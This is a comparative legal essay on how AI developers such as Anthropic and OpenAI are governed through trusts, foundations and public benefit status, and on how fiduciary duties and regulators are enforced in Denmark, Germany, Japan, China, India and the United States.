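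China had trust companies before it had a trust law. The best known, CITIC, dates from 1979. After the law passed in 2001, the industry grew to about 26 trillion yuan of assets by the end of 2017, mainly by selling investments to wealthy people and lending the money to property developers and local governments. Many investors treated these products as deposits with a higher interest rate, and expected the trust company to repay them even if the investment failed. In 2023, Zhongrong, one of the largest trust companies, missed payments to some of its investors.

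China had plenty of demand for trusts, which Berkowitz and colleagues would have counted in the law's favour, but people there wanted something different from a trust than an English family does. Teubner's idea of the legal irritant fits this history better than acceptance or rejection does. East Asian courts and lawyers know trusts well as a way to invest money, but have much less experience with trusts that pursue a purpose, which is the kind an AI company would need.

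### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that this status allowed directors to consider the public but left them accountable only to shareholders. The company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. It called the Trust an experiment and was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

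Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as the company. Its only important asset is the Class T stock, now a single share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public share offering, this stock generally gives the Trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. The stock carries no economic rights and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Unlike an English family trust, which protects valuable property for its eventual beneficiaries, the Trust exists to hold the power to appoint directors.

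*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing rules out any authority for the trustees over strategy or daily management. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trustees' other rights as the company's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees get advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

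Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms after consulting the company, and they may not own its shares. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. The original five had included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees' careers support his view, although a trustee can presumably hire technical advisers.

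Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a ban on owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can move straight into senior jobs at the company. A waiting period before such moves would be easy to add.

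In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up most of its seven-member board. The majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's four directors, resigned. That left three Trust directors on a board of six, with the chief executive able to break most ties. The Trust still had the right to a majority, but *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), noted on 7 October that it had not replaced Kreps.

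According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both would have good reason to sue if the trustees became so strict that they damaged the business. If the trustees instead became too friendly with management and stopped asking questions about safety, management would be very unlikely to sue, and most investors would have little to gain by suing. Enforcement is therefore weaker against the failure that the Trust's designers worried about more. Morley and colleagues mention no public official who can enforce the Trust.

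Lawyers describe three ways to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of them. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", and the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this provision early on because outsiders could not tell how many votes it took to overrule the trustees. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blogger who obtained the charter from Delaware found some voting thresholds but was only slightly reassured.

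More of the documents are now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the exhibits to the October filing. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust.

The founders' power would come from another special share, a single Class F share issued to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Under the filing, it would carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Public investors would therefore have very little control for a long time. This would protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to cut corners on safety, but it would also protect the founders.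 Kahn-Freund would have told a foreign lawmaker to study this distribution of power before copying the trust agreement.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the Trust's hold over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. The Trust's designers probably did not intend this. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

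### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a business that could take investors' money. In October 2025 it reorganised this business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. That power gave it more formal control than Anthropic's Trust had.

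The main legal difference is who can enforce the purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and in the United States each state's attorney general protects charitable assets there, a role American law inherited from England. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it had to deal with the attorneys general of both states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

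The attorneys general then attached conditions to the reorganisation. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A Foundation committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of important changes to its governance. Private shareholders would have been unlikely to bargain for such serious powers.

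Public enforcement also has weaknesses. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are elected politicians with many other duties, and they depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them about its models. California also has an interest in keeping a rich company in the state. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. Delaware required only that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.

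Legal control may also give little practical power in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. A court could not have helped the board, because nobody had disputed its authority. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they used the directors they appoint to remove a popular founder.

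### Foundations that own companies in Denmark and Germany

Civil-law countries already had the foundation, a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners. A foundation can control a company for a set purpose, as a trust can, so these countries did not need to import the trust. The foundation itself owns the company's shares, so ownership does not have to be split as it is in a trust, and creditors of its board members have no claim on the shares.

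Denmark has used foundations to control companies more than any other country. It has more than a thousand of them, which Danes call industrial foundations. The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876 and still controls the brewer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than those sold to the public.

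The founder of a Danish foundation must permanently give up the assets put into it. The foundation's board must pursue the purpose in its charter and needs official permission to change that purpose. The Danish Business Authority supervises the board and can remove members who neglect their duties. A foundation doesn't have to be a charity to have this public enforcer, since one of its purposes can be the success of a company.

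Danish companies owned by foundations do well by ordinary business standards. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 article by Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, found that they borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. An earlier article by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. This surprised economists, who would expect managers to become lazy when no owner stands to gain from their work.

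In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found better results where a foundation kept some distance from its company, for instance by having different people on the two boards. That finding counts against OpenAI's original arrangement, in which the two boards had almost the same members.

This evidence has two limitations. First, a founder is more likely to leave a good company to a foundation than a failing one, so some of these companies may have survived because they were strong to begin with. Second, the studies measured profit, debt and survival, and an AI company could do well on all three and still release a dangerous model. Danish foundations have shown that a company can last a century without ordinary owners, but they have rarely had to choose between their company's success and the safety of outsiders.

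Foundations do use their power over the companies they control. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to an American competitor, the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board over how fast to change the board's membership. The chair and six other directors left, and the head of the Foundation took over as chair. The dispute was commercial, but it shows that a foundation with a settled right to choose directors can replace most of a board within weeks.

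Germany has well-known examples too. The Carl Zeiss Foundation has owned an optics company since the nineteenth century. At the engineering company Bosch, a charity owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes, while a separate partnership has about 93% of the votes and almost no economic interest. Anthropic similarly separates votes from economic interest. The Trust has votes but no economic interest, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put about 5% of the company, in non-voting shares, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable spending.

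American lawyers have had less experience with such owners. Since 1969, tax law has generally prevented a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit does not cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one. Anthropic's Trust may look inventive partly because the usual European solution was hard to use in the United States.

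### The Trust rebuilt under other laws

If a company like Anthropic had started in Copenhagen, founders who wanted the same arrangement could have set up a foundation with the same purpose and let its board choose its own successors. They would have had to add some money, because a share with no economic rights is worth nothing and a Danish industrial foundation needs at least 300,000 kroner in capital, a trivial sum for an AI developer.

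Employee-elected directors could prevent a Danish foundation from holding a board majority. In Danish companies with at least 35 employees, the staff can elect half as many directors as everyone else does, rounded up. The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. In Denmark, the staff could add four more directors, leaving the foundation with four of eleven. It would need to choose six of the original seven to be sure of a majority.

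Investors would lose their failsafe under a Danish foundation, because it has no shareholders who could vote to abolish it and officials would have to approve any change of purpose. Critics of the Trust would welcome this, but Anthropic thought it needed a way to correct mistakes in an untested design, and early investors might not have put money into the company without one.

A German foundation would be similar in most respects. The authority in its home state would recognise it and supervise whether its board obeys the law and the foundation's charter, but not whether the board's decisions are wise. German company law is the greater difficulty, because in an ordinary stock corporation, special rights to appoint supervisory board members can cover at most a third of the shareholders' seats. A company with several thousand German employees would typically have a supervisory board of twelve,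 six for employees and six for shareholders, so a German version of the Class T share could fill two of the twelve seats.

German lawyers have found ways round this. Bosch is a private limited company. The founders of such a company can distribute votes as they like, but it cannot list its shares. The healthcare group Fresenius is a listed partnership limited by shares. A foundation owns its general partner, the company that manages it, although other investors own most of the capital. An AI company that planned to sell shares to the public would probably have to choose this form early.

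In China, a trust is invalid if its beneficiaries cannot be identified, unless its purpose is to serve the public welfare. Promoting science counts as public welfare, so the founders might get a trust for responsible AI accepted as charitable. Under the Charity Law of 2016, the trustee would have to be a charity or a licensed trust company. Five individual experts could advise the trustee but could not be the trustees. If the company were the settlor, it would also keep powers over the trustee meant to oversee it.

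A Chinese example suggests that a charitable trust may well do good with its money without being an independent owner of the company whose shares it holds. In 2018 the businessman Lu Weiding put his shares in Wanxiang Sannong, the parent of several listed companies, into a charitable trust in memory of his father. The trustee was a trust company from the same business group, and the listed companies continued to name Lu as the person who controlled them.

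China already has something like the Class T share, though the state holds it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Chinese law therefore allows a tiny shareholding to carry a special say over the board.

| Feature of Anthropic's Trust | Denmark | Germany | China |
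|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose without beneficiaries | Kept | Kept | Kept only if officials accept it as charitable |
| Individual experts who choose their successors | Kept | Kept | Lost; the trustee is a charity or trust company |
| One share that elects most of the board | Kept if the foundation fills enough seats to outnumber the staff's directors | Lost in a stock corporation; other company forms come close | Doubtful, especially after a public share sale |
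| Enforcement by the company and large shareholders | A public authority does this instead | A public authority does this instead | The settlor and officials have the main powers |
| Shareholders' failsafe | Lost | Lost | Lost, though the settlor keeps strong rights |

The Danish version seems better than the original in one important way, because an official with no stake in the company could act if the foundation's board stopped doing its job. That advantage depends on an agency that is honest, competent and willing to confront one of the country's largest employers. Denmark probably has such an agency, but in a country where ministers control the agency, the founders might reasonably prefer Anthropic's private enforcers despite their faults.

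### Data trusts

Reformers have also proposed trusts for the data used to build AI systems. A trustee would decide who may use people's data and would negotiate on their behalf. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts to the British government in 2017, and the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, ran three pilots, on wildlife crime, food waste and city services in Greenwich. In 2019 it concluded that trust law was unsuitable, partly because English law did not clearly treat data as property that a trustee could hold, and it suggested contracts or companies instead. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence replied that people could put their legal rights over data into a trust, even if the data themselves were not property. From 2021 a Cambridge-based initiative supported three more pilots, including one for patients' records at family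 doctors, but these mostly produced designs and public consultations. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a data trust for a new district full of sensors, then abandoned the project in 2020. The term "data trust" has spread much further than the use of legal trusts to manage data, even in England, where trust law originated.

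## Fiduciary duties and the courts that enforce them

Trustees and company directors both control other people's property and may be tempted to use it for themselves. Common-law judges restrain them through fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally for another person or for a purpose. The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI owe such duties, and some legal scholars want AI developers to owe them to users as well. Judges work out much of what loyalty requires only after somebody sues, so a country that copies the duty also needs people who will bring cases and courts that can decide them.

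### Why lawmakers leave loyalty open

Suppose a company director learns through her job that a valuable plot of land is for sale, and buys it for herself. A statute could prohibit that, but next time she might have her husband buy the land, resign and buy it a week later, or pass the tip to a friend who owes her a favour. A legislature cannot list every possibility, so common-law countries also have a general duty of loyalty that judges can apply to schemes the legislature did not foresee.

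An open-ended duty can be enforced only if somebody has standing, the legal right to sue. In this example the company is the victim, but the director and her colleagues decide whether it sues. Many countries therefore allow a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. As the Japanese firm Monolith Law Office explains, any compensation goes to the company and not to the shareholder who sued. Few people will pay much to bring such a case, so court fees strongly affect how many are brought.

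The shareholder also needs evidence, most of which is in the company's files. American plaintiffs can demand far more documents before trial than plaintiffs in most civil-law countries can. Finally, the judge has to be willing to condemn conduct that no statute mentions.

### Courts or regulators

Pistor and Xu (2002), in *Fiduciary Duty in Transitional Civil Law Jurisdictions*, start from the premise that no legislature can write a complete law, one that settles every future case, so someone has to decide the cases the drafters did not foresee. Courts decide them only after the event, and only when someone brings a dispute. Regulators can write rules in advance, investigate on their own initiative and stop an activity before it hurts anyone. These powers also let them block useful activities or extract favours from companies.

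Pistor and Xu argue that the choice between courts and regulators depends on how incomplete the law is, how much harm to expect, and how easily lawmakers can describe the risky actions in advance. If the law is nearly complete, courts are enough, because people already know what the penalty will be. If it is very incomplete, regulators do better where the harm could be large and the risky actions are easy to describe, as with safety standards for medicines and aircraft. Courts still do better where the harm is limited or the actions are too varied to describe.

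On this theory, company directors' loyalty is a matter for courts. Disloyalty comes in endless forms, and it mostly hurts the company's own shareholders, whom a court can compensate later. A regulator trying to ban every disloyal act in advance would hinder a lot of honest business.

AI developers could cause both kinds of harm. If an AI travel assistant steers its users towards hotels that pay a commission, each user loses a little money, and a court could deal with the loss afterwards. If thieves steal the weights of a powerful model, they could harm people who have never dealt with the developer, so a regulator should set security standards beforehand.

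The theory is less helpful when a model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody anticipated, because a court would act too late and a regulator would not know what to prohibit. Pistor and Xu's remarks on the stock market suggest a partial answer. Lawmakers cannot describe every securities fraud, but they can list the information that companies must publish. Likewise, lawmakers who cannot predict a model's dangers could still require its developer to test it and report the results.

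### Poland, Russia and Germany

Pistor and Xu looked for court decisions on loyalty and care in three civil-law countries. In Poland, company directors had to show the care of a "diligent trader", which the law did not explain. If the company did not sue a careless director, a shareholder had to wait a year before suing on its behalf. The Polish Supreme Court had not decided any such case involving a publicly traded company.

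An appeal court in Katowice decided a case on directors' duties in 1998. A regulator had fined a bank for mishandling its own share sale, and a shareholder wanted the board to repay the fine. The directors replied that they had left the sale to a colleague. The court held that delegating the sale did not normally excuse them. It also said that a diligent trader must take "all possible factual or legal measures" to meet an obligation. Pistor and Xu thought this standard far too broad to guide other directors.

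Russia took the opposite approach in its 1996 company law, which described conflicts of interest in great detail because the American advisers who helped draft it distrusted Russian courts. Shareholders and companies brought cases under the detailed rules, and Russia's highest commercial court had no occasion to interpret the general duty of good faith.

Even the detailed rules left gaps. The head of a company called Informenergo had a large indirect stake in a firm that the company made a property deal with, and he had somebody else sign the contract. A lower court decided he therefore had no conflict of interest. The highest commercial court reversed that decision in 2000, but a judge who read the statute more literally could have ruled for him. Pistor and Xu recommend combining the two approaches, with a statute that describes some typical violations and makes clear that judges can punish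 others.

Germany provides the best evidence that access to court matters, because the same judges worked under two different procedures. Shareholders could easily challenge decisions made at shareholders' meetings. Suing a manager was much harder, and until 1998 it generally required the support of shareholders with 10% of the capital. German courts developed a substantial body of law on the loyalty that shareholders owe one another, but had few chances to do the same for the duties of public company managers. In private limited companies, where suing managers was easier, the courts developed extensive law on managers' duties as well. The two kinds of company differ in other ways, but they share a legal tradition, so tradition cannot explain the contrast.

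### Civil law's own duties of loyalty

Gelter and Helleringer (2018) explain in *Fiduciary Principles in European Civil Law Systems* that German scholars developed a duty of loyalty for business partners and companies from the 1930s onwards, so German judges did not need to import one from England. The courts now treat it as part of a general principle that anyone who manages another person's property must act only in the owner's interest. They have gone further than English or French courts in applying it to shareholders. In 1995 the Federal Supreme Court held that even minority shareholders can owe loyalty to the others if their votes could block a rescue of the company.

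France relied more on specific rules. Certain deals between a company and its directors need approval, and a director who uses company assets for private purposes in bad faith commits a crime. French courts recognised a more general duty of loyalty only in 1996, and it remains narrower than Germany's.

Gelter and Helleringer think the common law has a separate category of fiduciary duties partly for historical reasons. An English contract requires each side to give something in return, so a person who agreed to look after a friend's property for nothing had made no contract. A separate court, run by the chancellor, developed the duties of such people. In civil-law countries, an unpaid promise to act for someone can be a contract, and the parties to any contract must show good faith, so a duty of loyalty could develop from contract law.

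Fiduciary duties therefore fit into civil law more easily than many English and American lawyers assume. A German legislator who wanted to require an AI company to act loyally towards its users could base the duty on good faith, without using the word "fiduciary". In France, a list of prohibited conflicts of interest might be easier to enforce.

### Japan's unused duty

Japan imported a duty of loyalty in 1950, during the American occupation. *Japanese, East Asian, and Transnational Fiduciary Orders* (2023) quotes the new provision, which required directors to "carry out their work loyally in the interests of the corporation". Japanese law already required directors to manage the company with care and restricted deals between a director and the company, so lawyers were unsure what the new words added. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that they only clarified the existing duty of care.

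That ruling may have received more weight than it deserves. Taoka (2019), in *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law*, notes that the case concerned a company's political donation and that no director had a conflict of interest. The court therefore did not have to decide what loyalty requires of a director who has such a conflict.

In a 2003 article, Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt found that the provision had gone almost unused for nearly 40 years. They attributed this to its poor fit with the rest of Japanese company law and with the way Japanese business worked. Directors were usually managers who had spent their whole careers at the company, the main bank monitored them, and friendly firms with little reason to sue held much of the stock.

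Shareholders who did want to sue faced a large court fee. Japanese courts charged plaintiffs in proportion to the amount they claimed, even though any money recovered in a derivative suit went to the company. City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm, describes a ¥47 billion claim against the directors of Nikko Securities, for which the trial court demanded a fee of ¥235 million. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court reduced the fee to ¥8,200, ruling that nobody could put a value on the claim.

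The legislature fixed the fee at ¥8,200 for all derivative suits later that year. Fujita (2005), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, reports that shareholders had brought only about 20 such suits between 1950 and 1990. He also gives the number waiting for a decision at the end of each year from 1993:

| End of year | District courts | District and high courts |
|---|---|---|
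| 1993 | 76 | 86 |
| 1995 | 148 | 162 |
| 1997 | 172 | 187 |
| 1999 | 202 | 220 |
| 2001 | 166 | 189 |
| 2003 | 150 | not available |
| 2005 | 102 | not available |

Slow cases appear in the table more than once, so the figures are not counts of new suits. Japan's stock market had also crashed shortly before the reform, giving shareholders more grievances. But a rise from about 20 suits in four decades to more than 200 open at once is hard to explain without the change in the fee. An industry representative later said that companies regretted accepting the reform so easily, whereas Kahn-Freund might have expected them to block it.

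The lawsuits did not clearly improve companies. West (2001), in *Why Shareholders Sue*, found that most plaintiffs lost, the few settlements were small, and share prices did not benefit directly. He thought lawyers' incentives explained most of the suits. Puchniak and Nakahigashi, in *Japan's love for derivative actions*, reply that this explanation overlooks people who sue for non-economic or irrational reasons.

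Lawsuits could still improve the behaviour of directors who are never sued. Fujita describes a study by Hirose and Yanagawa of how share prices reacted to the 1993 reform. Share prices did worse at companies whose directors were sued soon afterwards, and worst at those whose directors lost. This suggests that investors expected the new suits to target directors who were at fault. Fujita points out that this inference depends on the courts having later blamed the right directors, and that the benefits may not have exceeded the cost of worthless suits.

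The courts and the legislature later limited the risk to directors. Judges often required a bond from shareholders who appeared to be suing in bad faith. In 2000, after a trading scandal at Daiwa Bank, an Osaka court ordered eleven of the bank's current and former directors to pay $775 million, a record according to Aronson. The following year the legislature allowed companies to limit what directors owe for ordinary carelessness.

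The Daiwa directors had failed in their duty of care, and nobody had to show that they had enriched themselves. The surge in lawsuits therefore does not prove that Japan adopted American ideas about loyalty. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that directors who made a careless loan breached the duties of both care and loyalty, although they had no conflict of interest. Taoka still found the duty of loyalty notoriously vague in 2019. The lower fee made it practical for shareholders to sue, but Japanese judges continued to interpret loyalty in their own way.

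### Loyalty in Chinese courts

China added a duty of loyalty to its company law in 2005, borrowing from English and American law. Deng (2022), in *Legal Transplant as a Device of Legal Change in Transitional Economies*, collected 456 decisions on the duty from 2006 to 2020. They came from the Supreme People's Court and the intermediate and high courts serving Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

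| Subject of the case | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taking company property | 213 | 46.7% |
| Deals in which a manager had a personal interest | 137 | 30.0% |
| Taking business opportunities from the company | 24 | 5.3% |
| Receiving illegal income | 7 | 1.5% |
| Other | 75 | 16.4% |

Deng concluded that Chinese courts apply the duty much as common-law courts do. In one case, a director had his company sell its shares in a subsidiary for one yuan to another company in which he owned shares. None of the statute's specific prohibitions covered this, so a Shenzhen court applied the general duty of loyalty and cancelled the deal. In another case, a sales manager argued that he was not officially a senior officer, but a Beijing court decided that he counted as one based on his daily work.

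The statute prohibits a director from dealing with the company unless the shareholders or the company's own rules allow it, but courts usually left such deals in force and asked whether the price was fair, which is closer to modern American law.

Chinese courts did not always agree on the duties of supervisors, who watch over a company's directors. The statute applied some of its prohibitions only to directors and senior officers. A Beijing court dismissed a claim against a supervisor for that reason, while a Guangzhou court held that supervisors owed essentially the same duty of loyalty as directors. A revised law that took effect in 2024 extended the main prohibitions to supervisors.

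These decisions are good evidence against the view that civil-law judges cannot handle an open-ended duty. They are weaker evidence about China as a whole, because Deng chose places with highly developed economies and expert judges. Her databases were also incomplete. The number of cases she found rose from two in 2006 to 84 in 2020, but courts did not have to publish their decisions online until 2013, so part of the increase may reflect better records.

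Nearly half of the cases concerned taking company property, which any legal system would condemn. Only 24 concerned business opportunities, where judges have to use more imagination. Courts in different cities handled those cases differently.

All the companies in Deng's sample were privately held or had foreign investors. Chinese courts long discouraged lawsuits by shareholders of listed companies, many of which the state controls. Deng suggests that the government did not want large groups of angry investors to organise. In 2021 a court in Guangzhou awarded about 2.46 billion yuan to investors in a drug company, Kangmei, but that case was about false accounts. China's judges may be capable of enforcing the duty of loyalty in a large listed AI company but have few opportunities to do so.

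### Directors of public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance profit against wider interests. The Delaware statute does not specify how much weight each should get.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A user harmed by a model cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and make a choice that a sensible person could approve. A board that took a large safety risk to stay ahead of a competitor would probably pass that test if it had discussed the risk first.

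Judges have had very few chances to explain the balancing duty, and the people with standing to enforce it usually want higher profits. For now, public benefit status mainly lets directors spend money on safety without worrying that shareholders will sue them. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety questions, but it comes from conditions that two attorneys general imposed rather than from the ordinary statute.

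A company can also give up benefit corporation status if its shareholders agree. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up the status in 2024.

Civil-law countries have copied the idea but changed who enforces it. Italy introduced benefit companies in 2016, and its competition authority can act against those that mislead the public about their purpose. France followed in 2019 with the *société à mission*. An independent body must check whether such a company is pursuing its stated mission, and a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make a failing company stop using the label. Losing the label is a mild penalty for a large AI developer, but a French consumer group, unlike an American one, could at least ask a court to impose it.

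### Should AI companies owe loyalty to their users?

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argued in a 2016 article that some technology companies should be "information fiduciaries". People give these companies sensitive information, depend on their services and cannot see what happens to the data. Patients and clients are in a similar position with doctors and lawyers, who owe them care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin thought online companies should owe their users similar but narrower duties, which would still let them make money from data as long as they did not betray those users.

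Balkin was also trying to solve an American problem. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and companies can use it to challenge laws that limit what they do with information. American courts allow stricter limits on what lawyers can reveal about their clients, and Balkin hoped they would do the same for information fiduciaries. European countries already restrict the use of personal data by statute and have less need for the new category.

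Lina Khan, who later led the US Federal Trade Commission, and the legal scholar David Pozen criticised the proposal in 2019. They pointed out that Facebook's directors already owed loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when the company collects more data and keeps people online longer. In their view, the company could not be loyal to both its shareholders and its users. They also thought the duty was too vague to enforce, and feared that it would distract legislators from breaking up dominant companies or banning harmful business models.

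Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If the law required a company to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to comply, just as they have to obey pollution laws. He seems right, because investment advisers can owe loyalty to their clients even when they are companies with shareholders.

Khan and Pozen's point about business models is harder to answer. A judge who took loyalty seriously might have to prohibit most targeted advertising, which American courts would be reluctant to do based on one vague word. A more cautious judge would change very little. Balkin accepted that the duty should force companies to change how they make money, but a legislature could achieve that more predictably by listing the practices it wants to stop.

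Similar proposals for AI soon followed. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors argued that designers should minimise conflicts of interest in AI systems that advise people, and disclose any that remain. In 2023, Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out a procedure for designing and auditing a "fiduciary AI". In 2024, Ian Ayres and Balkin argued that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Holding those people and companies responsible matters for enforcement because an AI system has no money to pay compensation and legal penalties would not deter it.

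A duty of loyalty suits AI systems that act for people better than it suits social media. Someone who asks an AI agent to find a loan has given it a job much like a broker's, and a secret commission from the lender would be an ordinary breach of that duty. It is less clear what a loyal chatbot should do for a lonely user who wants to talk all night. Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect anyone else, since a perfectly loyal assistant would help its user commit fraud.

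Enforcement would be difficult even in the simple cases. The borrower may never learn about the commission, and the evidence would be in the developer's contracts with lenders and its instructions to the model. The amount at stake for each person would often be too small to justify a lawsuit. American users can sometimes sue as a group, although many companies' terms of service try to prevent it. In a country without effective group lawsuits, a legislature would do better to let a consumer association or public authority sue and demand the documents.

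### India's data fiduciaries

India has put the word "fiduciary" into its data protection law. A government committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed the term "data fiduciary" in 2018 to express the trust that people place in organisations holding their data. The committee's draft bill would have required these organisations to process data in a fair and reasonable way that respected people's privacy. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, kept the term but left out that general duty.

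The 2023 Act defines a data fiduciary as anyone who determines the purpose and means of processing personal data. This is almost exactly the European definition of a "controller", a word that does not suggest loyalty at all. The duties are mostly the familiar ones of data protection law:

| What a fiduciary typically owes | What the 2023 Act requires |
|---|---|
| To put the other person's interests first | No general duty |
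| To avoid conflicts of interest | No general duty |
| To hand over secret profits | Nothing |
| To take care | Reasonable security, and accurate data where it is likely to affect a decision about the person |
| To keep confidences | Consent or another permitted reason for using data, and notice of any breach |
| To answer to the other person in court | A complaints procedure, then a complaint to the Data Protection Board |

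The Act's rules on children come closest to a duty of loyalty. A data fiduciary must not process a child's data in ways likely to harm the child's well-being, and generally must not track children or target advertising at them. Under rules issued in November 2025, the largest data fiduciaries must also check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. Most of the Act's duties were due to take effect 18 months after those rules.

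The Data Protection Board can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but the money goes to the government. The Act also repeals an older provision that let people claim compensation for careless handling of sensitive data. It gives individuals duties too, with a fine of up to 10,000 rupees for offences such as making a frivolous complaint.

An AI company that trains a model on Indians' personal data may therefore be a data fiduciary without owing them loyalty in the common-law sense. Indian judges are familiar with that sense because trustees and company directors in India owe fiduciary duties. The judges might have used the word "fiduciary" to fill gaps in the Act, but the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board has the power to decide.

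## Independent commissions outside their home countries

Some laws, such as India's data protection law, require people to take their complaints to an agency instead of a court. These people need the agency to act against powerful companies, and sometimes against the government that appointed its members. Lawmakers who want such an agency have often copied the American independent commission. Congress created the first federal one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate railways, and later used the same design for trade, securities, broadcasting and labour relations.

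### The parts of a commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, had most of the usual features of an independent commission until 2026. The president nominates its five commissioners, and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three can belong to the same party. Their seven-year terms end in different years, so a new president inherits commissioners whom earlier presidents chose. The statute let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which ruled out removal over policy disagreements alone.

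A commission also needs money and staff. A minister who cannot dismiss the commissioners may still be able to cut their budget or staff their offices with people on loan from the ministry. Some regulators charge fees to the industry they regulate instead of relying on a yearly grant, although that can make them reluctant to offend the companies that pay. Finally, a commissioner who is dismissed unlawfully must be able to win in court, because a determined government can ignore limits on dismissal that judges will not enforce.

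### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from political control that a body's statute gives it, and actual independence is the freedom from political control that it has in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) gives Argentina's central bank as an example of how much the two can differ. The governor's legal term was four years, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors served an average of about 13 months.

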